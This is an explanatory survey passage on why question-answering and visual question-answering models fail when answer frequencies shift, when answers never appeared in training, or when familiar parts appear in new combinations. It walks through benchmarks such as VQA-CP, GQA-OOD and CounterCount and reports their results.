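# Why question-answering models fail on unseen answers and new combinations

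## What counts as an unseen answer or an unseen combination?

In question answering, a model receives a question, either alone or with documents or a picture, and returns an answer. When the question comes with a picture, as in "What color is the plate?", the task is called visual question answering (VQA). Models learn from large collections of questions with known answers, and they often do well on new questions that resemble those in the collection. Their accuracy falls, sometimes almost to zero, when the common answers differ from those in training, when the right answer never appeared in training, or when familiar things appear in a new combination. All of these failures produce wrong answers, but they differ in what the model had the chance to learn, so they need different tests and fixes.

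### How models learn to answer

A training example consists of a question, a target answer and, in some tasks, an image or a set of documents. *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) introduced the dataset used in much of the work on images. It has about 250,000 images and 760,000 questions, and each question has answers from ten people. A model's answer scores a full point if at least three of the ten people gave it, two thirds of a point if two did, and a third if one did.

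Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to lower a loss. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which for a single target answer is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to that answer. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The loss depends only on this probability, not on how the model computed it. If "yes" is usually the right answer, giving "yes" a high probability lowers the loss even when the model doesn't use the picture.

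A classifying model chooses from a fixed list of answers, so it can never return an answer that isn't on the list. The first VQA models chose from the 1,000 most frequent answers, which covered 82.67% of the answers in the training and validation data. Later classifiers used lists of around 3,000, and according to *Learning Answer Embeddings for Visual Question Answering* (2018), their developers dropped the training examples whose answer wasn't on the list.

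As *From Image to Language* (2023) describes them, a classifier picks the most probable whole answer given the image and question, while a generator picks the most probable next word given the image, the question and the words already written. The generator's loss is the sum of the cross-entropies of the individual words. In principle, it can produce an answer that never appeared in training. *Unifying Vision-and-Language Tasks via Text Generation* (Cho, Lei and colleagues, 2021) tested this by using the same underlying networks as classifiers and as generators. On 1,558 test questions whose best answer was outside a list of 3,129 answers, the classifiers scored about 7% and the generators about 13%. (The classifiers presumably score above zero through partial credit, since a less popular human answer may be on the list.) The gain is small, and some of these answers may not be unseen, because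 a rare answer can be missing from the list but still occur a few times in training.

For questions without a picture, the distinction between closed-book and open-book models matters more. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020) introduced the term closed-book question answering for the setting in which a model receives only the question and has to answer from its parameters. *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* (Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel, 2020) defines open-book models as those that first retrieve documents from Wikipedia and then extract or generate an answer from them. An open-book model may therefore find an answer in a document even if no training question has that answer.

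Researchers test a model on data held out from training. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) reports that for decades the one common requirement was that training and test data be different, and that researchers usually met it by splitting the data at random. Accuracy on held-out questions from the same distribution as the training set is called in-domain accuracy.

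### Four cases

Let P(q, v, a) be the share of training examples with question q, image v and answer a, and let P′(q, v, a) be the same share in the test set. For text-only tasks, v stands for the documents or is omitted. P(q, v, a) is zero for nearly every test example because the image is usually new. Useful definitions are therefore based on how often an answer a occurs, how often an object o occurs in the questions, and how often the two occur together.

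The answer prior is how often each answer occurs in the training data, either overall, P(a), or for one question type t, P(a | t). A question type is a group of questions with the same opening words, such as "what color is". In an answer distribution shift, the test distribution P′ differs from the training distribution, so that P′(a) ≠ P(a) or P′(a | t) ≠ P(a | t) for some answers. In the pure form of this shift, no relevant probability is zero, so every answer that is correct in the test is also correct somewhere in training. Benchmarks such as VQA-CP are meant to meet this condition. VQA-CP re-divides the VQA data to change which answers are common for each question type.

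An unseen answer is correct for at least one test question but for no training question. Its training probability P(a) is 0 and its test probability P′(a) is above 0, so P(q, v, a) = 0 for every question q and image v. The word may still occur elsewhere in training, as "green" does in the question "Is the plate green?".

In a held-out combination, both parts occur in training but never together, so P(o) > 0 and P(a) > 0 but P(o, a) = 0. The pair does occur at test time, so P′(o, a) > 0.

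In the fourth case, the question names an entity or uses a word that never appeared in training, so P(o) = 0 and P′(o) > 0. The right answer may still be familiar from training. Teney and van den Hengel (2016), in *Zero-Shot Visual Question Answering*, give the example "How many zebras are in this image?" for a model whose training questions never involved zebras. They require only the language of the questions and answers to be new, so the training pictures may contain zebras, and the model may even use an image recogniser that can identify them.

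*C-VQA* (Agrawal, Kembhavi and colleagues, 2017) illustrates a held-out combination with plates and stop lights. Training has a green plate and red stop lights, and the test asks about a red plate and a green stop light. The table uses the same objects and colours for every case. Each cell gives an invented number of questions per hundred, first in training and then in the test.

| Case | Object | Red (training → test) | Green (training → test) |
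|---|---|---|---|
| Random split, no change | plate | 10 → 10 | 40 → 40 |
| | stop light | 40 → 40 | 10 → 10 |
| Answer prior changes | plate | 40 → 10 | 10 → 40 |
| | stop light | 40 → 10 | 10 → 40 |
| Unseen answer ("green") | plate | 50 → 0 | 0 → 50 |
| | stop light | 50 → 0 | 0 → 50 |
| Held-out combination | plate | 0 → 50 | 50 → 0 |
| | stop light | 50 → 0 | 0 → 50 |
| Unseen entity (stop light) | plate | 50 → 0 | 50 → 0 |
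| | stop light | 0 → 50 | 0 → 50 |

A standard statistical correction shows how different these rows are. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) studies label shift, in which the frequency of each answer changes but the distribution of inputs for each answer stays the same: P′(q, v | a) = P(q, v | a). Its example is a pneumonia detector trained on X-rays of patients of whom 0.1% were ill, then used during an outbreak, when the disease looks the same but is more common. One can repair such a model by weighting each training example by w(a) = P′(a)/P(a). In the table's row where the answer prior changes, red gets the weight 20/80 = 0.25 and green gets 80/20 = 4.

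For the unseen answer, the denominator is zero and no weight exists, which is why Lipton and colleagues have to assume that every answer in the test has positive probability in training. The correction also fails for the held-out combination. Red and green each make up half of training and half of the test, so both weights equal 1 and the correction changes nothing, although the right colour for each object has reversed. The answer frequencies do change if they are counted separately for each object. The weights are also 1 when the stop light is the unseen entity, and reweighting examples of plates can't produce an example of a stop light.

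Real questions can belong to several cases at once. A question may name an unknown animal and have an unknown breed as its answer.

### When is a combination new?

Compositional generalisation means correctly handling new combinations of parts that each occur in training. The idea goes back to Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who argued in 1988 that anyone who understands "John loves Mary" must also understand "Mary loves John", and that neural networks of the time lacked this systematic ability. In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) made the same criticism of newer networks using SCAN, a set of commands such as "jump twice" that a model must translate into actions. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) reports more favourable evidence for large language models than for those earlier networks.

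A definition of an unseen combination must specify what the parts are. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, also ask in which contexts each part appeared during training. They use a scale that Robert Hadley proposed in 1994. The weakest level requires a system to handle new combinations of familiar words when each word has already appeared in the same grammatical position. For example, "Mary loves John" is new, but training included Mary as a subject and John as an object. The middle level extends this ability to embedded clauses. Strong systematicity requires a system to handle a word in a position that it never occupied in training. Two tests of "new combinations" may therefore be at opposite ends of this scale.

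Datasets also differ in what they treat as a part and what they treat as a combination. For C-VQA, Agrawal and colleagues reduced every question to its content words, so that "What color are the cones?" became "what", "color", "cone". They grouped questions that had the same reduced form and the same answer, and put each whole group in either the training set or the test set. They used a greedy procedure to assign the groups so that the training set covered as many of the test words as possible. It covered 73.5% of the distinct test words, or 98.8% when words are weighted by frequency, so some of the held-out combinations also contain unseen words.

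*Beyond I.I.D* (Gu, Sadler and colleagues, 2020) classifies questions to a knowledge base, a database of entities and the relations between them. The parts of a question are the relations, classes and functions (such as counting) in the formal query behind it. If all of these occur in training but the query as a whole does not, the question tests compositional generalisation; if at least one is missing from training, it is zero-shot. Entities do not count as parts, so a question about a theatre that is missing from training can still be classed as ordinary.

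*Challenges in Generalization in Open Domain Question Answering* (Liu, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) divides questions answered from general knowledge into the question word, the verb, the named entities and the remaining phrases. It defines a question as compositional when several training questions together contain all these parts but no single one does. Unlike C-VQA, it does not count the answer as a part. A compositional question under this definition may therefore have an unseen answer, so scores on the two kinds of test do not measure the same thing.

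Language models that first train on web text raise a further difficulty, because an answer missing from the question-answering data may still appear in the web text. *CompoST* (2025) points out that many of these text collections are not public and that the public ones are too large to check for much more than exact matches. In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) searched the open collection of 97 million documents used to train nanochat, a family of small models. For each question, they retrieved 100 documents by keyword search, looked for the answer string, and had another language model judge whether the passage answered the question. They found the string for 73.9% of the questions in Natural Questions, a set of Google queries, and 66.2% of the questions also passed the model's check. Without documents, one nanochat model correctly answered 19.6% of the questions whose answers the search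 had found and 0.8% of the rest. That gap suggests that the division into seen and unseen answers is mostly sound, even though a search of 100 documents can miss an answer.

### Why a random split hides all four cases

A random split takes training and test questions from one pool, so P′ differs from P only by chance. The test score is therefore a fair estimate of accuracy on further questions from that pool, but a model can raise it by using whatever regularities the pool happens to have.

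The answer prior is the clearest example. The original VQA split follows an existing division of the images but behaves like a random split. In C-VQA, re-dividing the data at random raised the accuracy of the model tested by only about one percentage point. Agrawal and colleagues found that "yes" makes up 58.83% of the answers to yes/no questions in the original VQA data. Always answering "yes" scored 29.66% on the whole test, and giving the most popular answer for each question type scored 37.54%. A network given only the question reached 50.39%, while their best model, which also received the image, reached 57.75%. When the test has the same priors as training, in-domain accuracy cannot show whether a model used the image or guessed from those priors.

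Unseen answers and words are rare, so each has almost no effect on the average score. An answer with share π of the pool is absent from n randomly drawn training questions with probability of roughly (1 − π)ⁿ. For an answer to one question in a thousand, and 10,000 training questions, that is about 0.00005. Of the 42,031 test questions in the ordinary split of Visual7W, a multiple-choice VQA dataset, Teney and van den Hengel counted 528 with an unseen word in the question and 740 with one in the correct answer. They built a new split by holding out for testing some of the words that occur fewer than 20 times, so that every test item contains at least one. *An Empirical Evaluation of Visual Question Answering for Novel Objects* (2017) held out whole objects instead and reported drops in performance of up to 28%.

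An average score can hide a model's failure on unseen answers. Lewis and colleagues examined three sets of factual questions with random splits and found that between 57.9% and 71.7% of test questions had answers that also appeared in training. Around 30% of the test questions were paraphrases of training questions, most of them differing by a word or two. BART, a closed-book model, scored 26.5% on Natural Questions overall, but 67.6% on the repeated questions and 0.8% on those with unseen answers.

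A random split produces test examples that are new as a whole but contain pairings already seen in training. Lake and Baroni trained networks on a random 80% of SCAN's 20,910 commands, and the best one got 99.8% of the rest right. A test command in this split, such as "jump opposite right after walk around right thrice", consists of phrases that each occur dozens of times in training. When they instead trained networks on "jump" only by itself, along with every kind of compound command for the other verbs, the best network got 1.2% of compound commands with "jump", such as "jump twice", right. Similarly, 32.49% of the question-answer pairs in the validation set of the ordinary VQA split also occur in the training set, while C-VQA has no such overlap.

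A test that exposes any of the four cases has to be an out-of-distribution (OOD) test, meaning that its distribution was deliberately made, or is known, to differ from the training distribution. *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (2020) found across a range of language tasks that random splits consistently overestimate performance, and recommends more diverse data or, failing that, deliberately adversarial splits. *Splytters* (2026), a software library for making adversarial splits, shows one classifier scoring 98% on a random split of a toy dataset and between 59% and 91% on five adversarial ones. The spread among the five shows that a model's OOD accuracy is specific to the split used. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) advises choosing the split to suit the purpose of the evaluation. For unseen answers and held-out combinations, that means deciding beforehand which probabilities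 should be zero in training and checking that the others are not zero.

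## How much accuracy do models lose when the common answers change?

Models lose from about 5 to almost 50 percentage points of accuracy, depending largely on how much the answer frequencies change. The most drastic tests use answers that were almost never correct for the same kind of question in training. When the tested answers were rare in training but not that rare, models that use the picture usually lose less than ten points.

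### How VQA-CP reverses the common answers

VQA-CP, the re-divided VQA data mentioned above, takes its name from "changing priors". Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, made one version from the first VQA dataset and a second from VQA v2, a later edition in which each question comes with two similar images that have different answers. They pooled the training and validation questions, since the answers to the official test questions are not public, and divided the pool as follows:

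1. Group all questions that have the same question type and the same correct answer. "What color is the dog?" with the answer "white" joins "What color is the plate?" with the answer "white". The question about the dog goes into a different group if the answer is "black".
2. Go through the groups one at a time and put each in the test set, unless it is already in the training set.
3. After each step, list the words in the question types and answers of the test groups that no training group contains yet. Among the groups without a place, find the one that covers most of these words and put it in the training set.
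4. Stop when the test set holds about a third of the data, and put all remaining groups in the training set.

Each group stays whole, so any pairing of a question type with an answer appears in either the training set or the test set, but not both. In the first version, the most common answer to "what sport" questions is "tennis" in training and "skiing" in the test.

The third step keeps most of the test vocabulary in the training set. In version 2, the training questions contain 99.01% of the distinct content words in the test questions, and the 1,000 most common training answers cover 95.72% of the test answers. An answer counts as covered even if it occurs in training only with another question type. For example, "black" might be a training answer to "what color are the" but never to "what color is the". In the notation of the previous section, P(a) is above zero for nearly all test answers,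 while P(a | t) is close to zero. This change is much larger than the one in the invented example of the plates and stop lights.

P(a | t) isn't exactly zero, because annotators disagree. A question's group depends on a single correct answer, but its ten annotators may have given several. If seven people call a plate grey and three call it white, the question belongs to the "grey" group, but "white" also earns a full point under the VQA scoring rule. A model that always gives the most common training answer for the question type should score zero on VQA-CP, but it scores 8.76% on version 2. Agrawal and colleagues attribute the difference to disagreement among annotators.

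### What the first models lost

Agrawal and colleagues trained each model separately on the ordinary and VQA-CP training sets, then tested each version on the corresponding questions. Three of the models recur in the literature. Neural module networks (NMN) combine specialised modules to match the structure of each question. Stacked attention networks (SAN) give more weight to the parts of the image that are relevant to the question. Multimodal compact bilinear pooling (MCB) won the VQA Challenge in 2016. The table gives accuracy in per cent, first on the ordinary split of VQA v2 and then on VQA-CP v2.

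| Model | All questions | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer per question type | 32.06 → 8.76 | 64.42 → 19.36 | 26.95 → 11.70 | 8.76 → 2.39 |
| Question-only network | 43.01 → 15.95 | 67.95 → 35.09 | 30.97 → 11.63 | 27.20 → 7.11 |
| Same network with image | 51.61 → 19.73 | 73.06 → 34.25 | 34.41 → 11.39 | 39.85 → 14.41 |
| NMN | 51.62 → 27.47 | 73.38 → 38.94 | 33.23 → 11.92 | 39.93 → 25.72 |
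| SAN | 52.02 → 24.96 | 68.89 → 38.35 | 34.55 → 11.14 | 43.80 → 21.74 |
| MCB | 59.71 → 36.33 | 77.91 → 41.01 | 37.47 → 11.96 | 51.76 → 40.57 |

The losses are largest on yes/no questions, where MCB fell by 36.9 points. Every model did worse than random guessing, which would get about half of these questions right. The models had learned which answer was usual for each question type, and in the test that answer was usually wrong. Poor vision alone can't explain the scores, since a model that ignored the image and favored neither answer would still get about half right.

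On number questions, MCB scored 11.96% and the question-only network 11.63%, so MCB gained almost nothing from the image. On the remaining questions, such as those about colours and objects, MCB lost only 11.2 points and stayed more than 33 points ahead of the question-only network, so it must have got most of those answers from the image.

The question-only network can rely only on priors, so its fall from 43.01% to 15.95% shows that VQA-CP removes most of the accuracy a model can get without the image. SAN is 9.01 points ahead of the question-only network on both splits, so it lost exactly as much accuracy as that network and kept the advantage it got from the image. MCB's lead grew from 16.70 to 20.38 points.

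This suggests that the change in answer frequencies accounts for most of the loss in these two models. The exact match for SAN is partly a coincidence, because SAN lost less than the question-only network on yes/no questions and more on the other two kinds. The simplest network that uses the image doesn't fit the pattern, since its lead over the question-only version shrank from 8.60 to 3.78 points.

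NMN's design should help with new combinations, but it still lost 24 points. Agrawal and colleagues suspect that an additional component that encodes the whole question had learned the priors. NMN scored slightly below SAN on the ordinary split but above it on VQA-CP, so the ranking on an in-domain test doesn't always hold when the priors change. C-VQA would not have shown this as clearly, because its held-out combinations leave the answer frequencies for each question type nearly unchanged.

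The paired images in VQA v2 were meant to make guessing less successful, and they helped somewhat. The question-only network scored 48.23% on the ordinary split of VQA v1 and 43.01% on VQA v2. But the training and test sets still had the same common answers, and MCB's accuracy fell nearly as much on VQA-CP v2 (23.4 points) as on VQA-CP v1 (26.6 points).

All of these models date from 2017 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. The two scores in each cell also come from different training sets and different test questions, so part of the gap may come from one set of questions being harder.

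### Rare and common answers in one test set

One can avoid this weakness by training a model once and comparing its accuracy on rare and common answers within the same test set. Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues (2020) built the GQA-OOD benchmark to do this in *Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?*. They based it on GQA, a dataset of real photographs with questions that a program generated from annotations of the objects and their relations. They left the training set unchanged and reorganised only the validation and test questions.

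Whether an answer is rare depends on the question. Red is a common colour for roses and an unusual one for violets, so Kervadec and colleagues compared answers within small groups of questions, such as all those about the colour of a rose. To find groups with a strong prior, they calculated the normalised entropy of the answers:

ē = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log d

Here pᵢ is the share of answer i, and d is the number of different answers in the group. The value is 1 if all answers are equally common and approaches 0 as one answer dominates. They kept the groups with a value below 0.9 and, within each, classed an answer as rare if its count was at most 1.2 times the average count per answer.

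Suppose a group has 100 questions about roses, and the answer is "red" for 70 of them, "white" for 20 and "yellow" for 10. The normalised entropy is 0.73, so the group is kept. The average count per answer is 33.3 and the threshold is 40, so "red" is common and "white" and "yellow" are rare. This procedure gave 1,733 GQA test questions with common answers and 1,063 with rare ones.

The best model, LXMERT, correctly answered 57.7% of the questions with common answers and 49.8% of those with rare answers. Across the five models that used the image, the gap ranged from 4.7 to 7.9 points. A network given only the question scored 34.8% and 24.0%, a gap of 10.8 points.

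These gaps are much smaller than the losses on VQA-CP, but the test is much milder. The rare answers can still occur in training for the same kind of question, and the training set was a version of GQA whose creators had already evened out the answers somewhat. The threshold of 1.2 also counts answers as rare when they are slightly more common than average. When Kervadec and colleagues lowered it, accuracy on the rarest answers fell to about 30 points below the overall score. At a threshold of 0.3, LXMERT gave a common answer 42% of the time when a rare one was correct, compared with 25% at the original threshold.

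They also varied the answer frequencies directly by training one network, BUTD, on the evened-out version of GQA and on equally large samples of the raw version, in which the common answers dominate more. Overall accuracy hardly differed, at 60.7% and 59.8%. But on the rarest answers, the network scored 24.6% after training on the evened-out data and 18.3% after training on the raw data. Since the architecture was the same, the six-point difference must come from the training data. This is more direct evidence for the effect of answer frequencies than the comparison between two VQA splits.

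Questions with rare answers are not much harder to reason about than questions with common ones. Kervadec and colleagues trained a model that received the correct list of objects from the annotations instead of the photograph, and its accuracy was nearly the same for both kinds of question. The accuracy gap between rare and common answers therefore seems to arise mostly when a model has to recognise the objects itself and does so imperfectly.

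### When every training answer is in the first sentence

The same problem occurs in reading comprehension, where a model answers a question about a passage of text, without any images. Many models answer by marking the words where the answer starts and ends. Such a model is a classifier whose possible answers are positions in the text, and it can learn that some positions are correct more often than others.

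Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Look at the First Sentence*, tested this on SQuAD, a dataset with 87,599 training questions about short passages. They trained BERT, a widely used language model at the time, only on the 28,263 questions whose answer is in the first sentence of the passage. BERT then scored 37.48 F1 on the ordinary SQuAD development set. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and reflects how many words the model's answer shares with the correct one. When BERT was trained on the same number of randomly chosen questions, it scored 85.06, so having less training data than the full set explains very little of the loss.

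The drop in scores came from questions whose answers were outside the first sentence. BERT scored 85.81 when the answer was in the first sentence and 12.12 when it wasn't. Two other models lost about 43 points each. BiDAF fell from 70.52 to 27.92, and XLNet, which encodes positions relative to each other, fell from 88.32 to 45.27.

Ko and colleagues then kept the same questions and changed only the passages. BERT's score rose to 81.90 when they shuffled the sentences of each training passage, and to 81.18 when they cut each training passage down to its first sentence. The 28,263 questions are therefore nearly enough to train BERT to find an answer anywhere in a passage. With the unmodified passages, BERT learned a rule about position instead, because position narrowed down every training answer to one sentence.

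They also prevented this without changing the passages. During training, they added a term favouring the first sentence to the model's output, so that learning the same preference would reduce the loss less. They removed the term for the test, and BERT scored 81.64.

The experiment is artificial, since no real dataset has all its answers in the first sentence. BERT trained on the whole of SQuAD did about equally well on both kinds of question (88.68 and 88.61). But the experiment isolates the effect of answer frequencies better than VQA-CP does. The test requires no new words or combinations of objects, yet BERT loses 48 points when the position of the answers changes.

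### Pictures that contradict what is usual

Current vision-language models join an image encoder to a large language model and learn from huge collections of text and images. Researchers usually can't count how often each answer was correct in that data. Instead, they rely on common knowledge, such as dogs having four legs, and alter an image so that the usual answer is wrong. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) used images of 91 well-known animals (23 birds and 68 mammals), each with one extra leg.

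A model might fail on a picture of a five-legged dog because the image is confusing, so *CounterCount* also tests people on the same images. Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make ordinary pictures and then change the number of one feature in each, such as a car's wheels or a rabbit's ears. They checked the resulting 554 pairs by hand and asked how many of the feature each image showed, with four options that always included the usual number and the correct one. People who saw each image for a few seconds got 98.9% of the ordinary images and 97.5% of the altered ones right by majority vote. The average accuracy of 16 models fell from 91.6% on the ordinary images to 49.5% on the altered ones.

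The models gave the usual number in 39.1% of all answers to altered images and another wrong number in 11.4%. The usual number therefore accounts for 77% of the errors, although random errors would match it only a third of the time. Poor counting also causes some errors, since accuracy on altered images fell from 69% when the correct number was two to 20% when it was seven or more. Models gave the usual number far more often when a feature was missing (64–67%) than when there was an extra one (22–36%).

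The 16 models included two commercial ones from the summer of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy on ordinary images, at 96.9%, but scored 47.5% on the altered ones, compared with 64.6% for the open model Gemma-4 31B. Alzahrani and colleagues had switched off these models' step-by-step reasoning, so accuracy may be higher in normal use. However, switching it on in four open models raised accuracy on altered images by only 3.8 points on average. Warning the models that some images were altered raised the average accuracy of all 16 by 4.3 points.

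The prior here seems to depend mainly on what the image shows, whereas in VQA-CP it depends on the first words of the question. When Alzahrani and colleagues replaced "this parrot" with "this animal" in the question, accuracy barely changed, so the models didn't need the animal's name to give the usual number of legs.

A false statement in the question can also lead a model to an answer that contradicts the image. *VTK-Bench* (Lu, Zheng and colleagues, November 2026) separates the two sources of error with a test of 300 items in which the image, the wording of the question and common knowledge each point to a different answer. One item offers the options 4, 6 and 8. The usual number is 4, the question suggests 6, and the image shows 8. In a second version, the question suggests 8 and the image shows 6.

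Lu and colleagues counted an item only if the model answered correctly when all three sources agreed and gave the usual answer when it had no image. Between 93.7% and 98.0% of the items passed, depending on the model. The table shows how often six of the 11 models chose each answer, in per cent.

| Model | Answer in the image | Usual answer | Answer in the question text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 31B | 79.7 | 18.2 | 2.1 |
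| Qwen3.8 27B | 69.9 | 28.3 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 63.9 | 29.6 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 55.7 | 33.8 | 10.5 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 37.6 | 47.7 | 14.7 |
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 17.9 | 42.5 | 39.6 |

In the Qwen3-VL family, the largest model followed the false text about a sixth as often as the smallest, but gave the usual answer about 70% as often. Larger models are therefore much better at resisting a misleading question, but their bias toward the usual answer remains a problem.

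The figures for the usual answer may be too high, though, because Lu and colleagues always listed it as option A, in both the preliminary checks and the test. A model that tends to choose A would pass the checks and then appear to follow the prior. The test also has few items and covers only open models with up to 32 billion parameters.

If priors cause these errors, a stronger prior should cause more of them. Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, tested this on images such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder, where one would expect a parrot. For each image, they first measured how strongly a model preferred the usual answer without the image, as a difference π on a logarithmic scale. They kept only images for which the model did prefer it. Then they showed the model the image at different levels of blur or noise and fitted the equation

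log(P / (1 − P)) = a log τ − bπ + c

where P is the probability that the model prefers the answer in the image, and τ is the clarity of the image.

On the clear images, the 11 open models that Vankadaru and DuTell tested preferred the answer in the image in 64–82% of cases. Both a and b were positive in every model, although in one model the estimate of b was too uncertain to rule out zero. For LLaVA-1.5, b was 0.22, so one more unit of preference for the usual answer multiplies the odds of the correct answer by about 0.8. They also strengthened or weakened the prior in three models by adding a few words before the statement, and the answers shifted as predicted. But clarity and prior strength together explain only 3–10% of the variation between cases, so something else about the individual images matters more.

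Vankadaru and DuTell repeated part of the experiment with three commercial models from the second half of 2026: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Clearer images made the correct answer more likely in all three. The models kept the correct answer in 83–91% of cases when the image was cropped to the unexpected object, but in 30–51% when it was cropped at random to the same size. A random crop may leave out the decisive object, so falling back on the usual answer is reasonable and not a failure in CounterCount's sense. The lower figures still suggest that these models, too, draw on priors when the image gives them little information.

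### Is the visual ability missing or overridden?

A model that says a three-legged peacock has two legs may be unable to count the legs, or it may be able to count them but still give the usual number. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, tried to tell these explanations apart by putting worked examples in the prompt. Each example is another image with a question and its correct answer, such as a five-legged dog with the answer 5. The examples don't change the model's parameters, so if a handful of them corrects the error, the model could probably count legs all along.

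Wang and colleagues used five tasks: counting legs, naming an animal's colour, naming a traffic sign's shape, judging an object's direction, and judging its position relative to another object. Their main test had 650 images that matched expectations and 510 altered ones. They spread the answers in the examples as evenly as possible over all options, so that a model couldn't improve just by copying the most common answer.

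With 16 examples, Qwen3-VL 235B's accuracy rose by 27.2 points on altered images and 2.9 points on ordinary ones. This suggests that the examples did more than explain the task or the answer format, which should have helped on both kinds of image. The 32-billion-parameter version gained 15.1 points on altered images and lost 1.6 on ordinary ones. The smaller versions gained less, and their gains were less specific to altered images. Models with around 30 billion parameters from five families all improved on the two kinds of image combined, by 9.7 to 30.3 points.

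Gemma-4 31B shows the largest effect in counting, where its accuracy rose from 21.3% to 70.1% on animals with an altered number of legs. Wang and colleagues report that *Vision Language Models are Biased* had found little benefit from worked examples, which they attribute to too few examples with too little variety in the answers.

Typically, half of the examples show something unusual, so they might teach a model to avoid the usual answer rather than to use the image better. There are signs of this in the counting task, where Qwen3-VL 235B's accuracy on ordinary animals fell by 6.3 points. But experiments with the 32-billion-parameter version show that this can't be the whole explanation. Its accuracy on the counting task was 32.1% without examples and 54.4% with 16 of them. When Wang and colleagues replaced the images in the examples with blank ones but kept the questions and answers, accuracy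 fell to 28.4%, so the spread of answers alone doesn't help. Examples of counting simple shapes, which included no unusual animals, raised accuracy from 32.1% to 43.5%, about half of the full gain.

These results suggest that the model often had the visual ability but its prior overrode it. The evidence is weaker for direction and relative position. In the direction task, all the altered images show objects facing up or down and none of the ordinary ones do, so the model may have had trouble with those directions whatever the object was. The colour and shape tasks don't have this problem, and on their altered images Qwen3-VL 235B gained 18.9 points for colour and 15.6 for shape.

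Worked examples help less when a model is weak at the skill being tested. In the leg-counting task, they raised accuracy less for animals with four or five legs than for animals with fewer. Wang and colleagues also tested images with 8 to 16 simple shapes, where the examples improved accuracy for some numbers and lowered it for others, including 10 and 15. These images have no usual number for a model to default to, so the remaining errors came from counting.

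## How well do models answer when the correct answer never appeared in training?

How well models answer these questions depends mostly on whether they can look the answer up. On Natural Questions, a set of Google queries, the best closed-book model that Lewis and colleagues tested correctly answered 9.4% of the questions with unseen answers, and the best open-book model 34.5%. Unseen answers also tend to be rare, and their questions are usually new, which accounts for some of the lost accuracy.

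### Repeated questions and repeated answers

Lewis and colleagues measured how many test answers also appeared as training answers in Natural Questions, TriviaQA (questions from trivia websites) and WebQuestions (search-engine questions whose answers are entries in a database). They compared answers automatically, ignoring capitals, punctuation and articles, and counted a test answer as seen if any accepted form of it matched an accepted form of a training answer. TriviaQA had the highest share of seen answers, at 71.7%, probably because it has an average of 13.7 accepted forms per answer. Natural Questions has an average of only 1.2, and 63.6% of its test answers were seen.

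Programs can't reliably recognise repeated questions, so three annotators searched for them by hand. For each of 1,000 random test questions per dataset, they read up to 50 training questions with similar answers. They counted the test question as repeated if any of these was a paraphrase with the same answer. They found repeats for 27.5% to 33.6% of the test questions, depending on the dataset. On 100 examples that two people annotated, they agreed 93% of the time (Cohen's kappa 0.85, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

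The table shows the percentage of Natural Questions that each model answered correctly. Among the open-book models, FiD and RAG write their answers, while DPR copies a span of words from a passage. FiD reads 100 Wikipedia passages at once. T5-11B is a closed-book model with 11 billion parameters, and BART is a much smaller one. The nearest-neighbour program only finds the most similar training question and returns its answer.

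| Model | Type | Repeated question | New question, seen answer | Unseen answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD | open-book | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| RAG | open-book | 70.7 | 34.9 | 24.8 |
| DPR | open-book | 69.4 | 34.6 | 19.3 |
| T5-11B | closed-book | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| BART | closed-book | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Nearest neighbour | copies a training answer | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |

The nearest-neighbour program can't return an unseen answer, so it was bound to score zero on these questions. BART doesn't have this limit, but it scored hardly any better. Over the whole test set, the nearest-neighbour program scored 26.7% and BART scored 26.5%.

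Most of the drop in accuracy comes from new questions, even when their answers appeared in training. T5-11B lost 55 points when only the question was new, and another 12.8 when the answer was also unseen. FiD lost 23 points and then 13.8. In relative terms, unseen answers hurt the closed-book models more. FiD kept 71% of the accuracy it had on new questions with seen answers, while T5-11B kept 42% and BART kept 8%. Some of the new questions also combine familiar parts in new ways, which Liu and colleagues treat as a separate category.

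Lewis and colleagues point out that unseen answers are also rarer on average, because common answers such as countries, whole numbers and famous people are likely to occur in the training set. Their random examples of seen answers include "India", "Zeus" and "8", while the unseen ones include "Hermann Ebbinghaus" and "Camshaft". A model may therefore fail on an unseen answer because the subject is obscure.

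WebQuestions has only 3,778 training questions, so even a well-known answer like "Queen Victoria" is unseen. On questions with unseen answers, T5-11B got 22.0% right, about the same as the open-book DPR at 22.2%, while BART got only 1.6%. These results hint that models do better when the answer is well known, but only if they have stored the fact.

### The ceiling of a fixed answer list

In *Reassessing Evaluation Practices in Visual Question Answering*, Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues (2022) calculated how much a fixed answer list limits the accuracy of a classifier trained on one VQA dataset and tested on another. They assumed that the classifier correctly answers every question whose answer is on its list, so the resulting score is the highest that any classifier with that list could achieve.

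They used four datasets. VQA v2 and GQA appeared in the previous section. Visual Genome has questions about photographs or regions of them, but no yes/no questions. VizWiz consists of photographs that visually impaired people took and the questions they asked aloud. Each cell of the table gives the ceiling and then the score of a real model, both in per cent. The model is the generative version of ALBEF, which isn't limited to the list.

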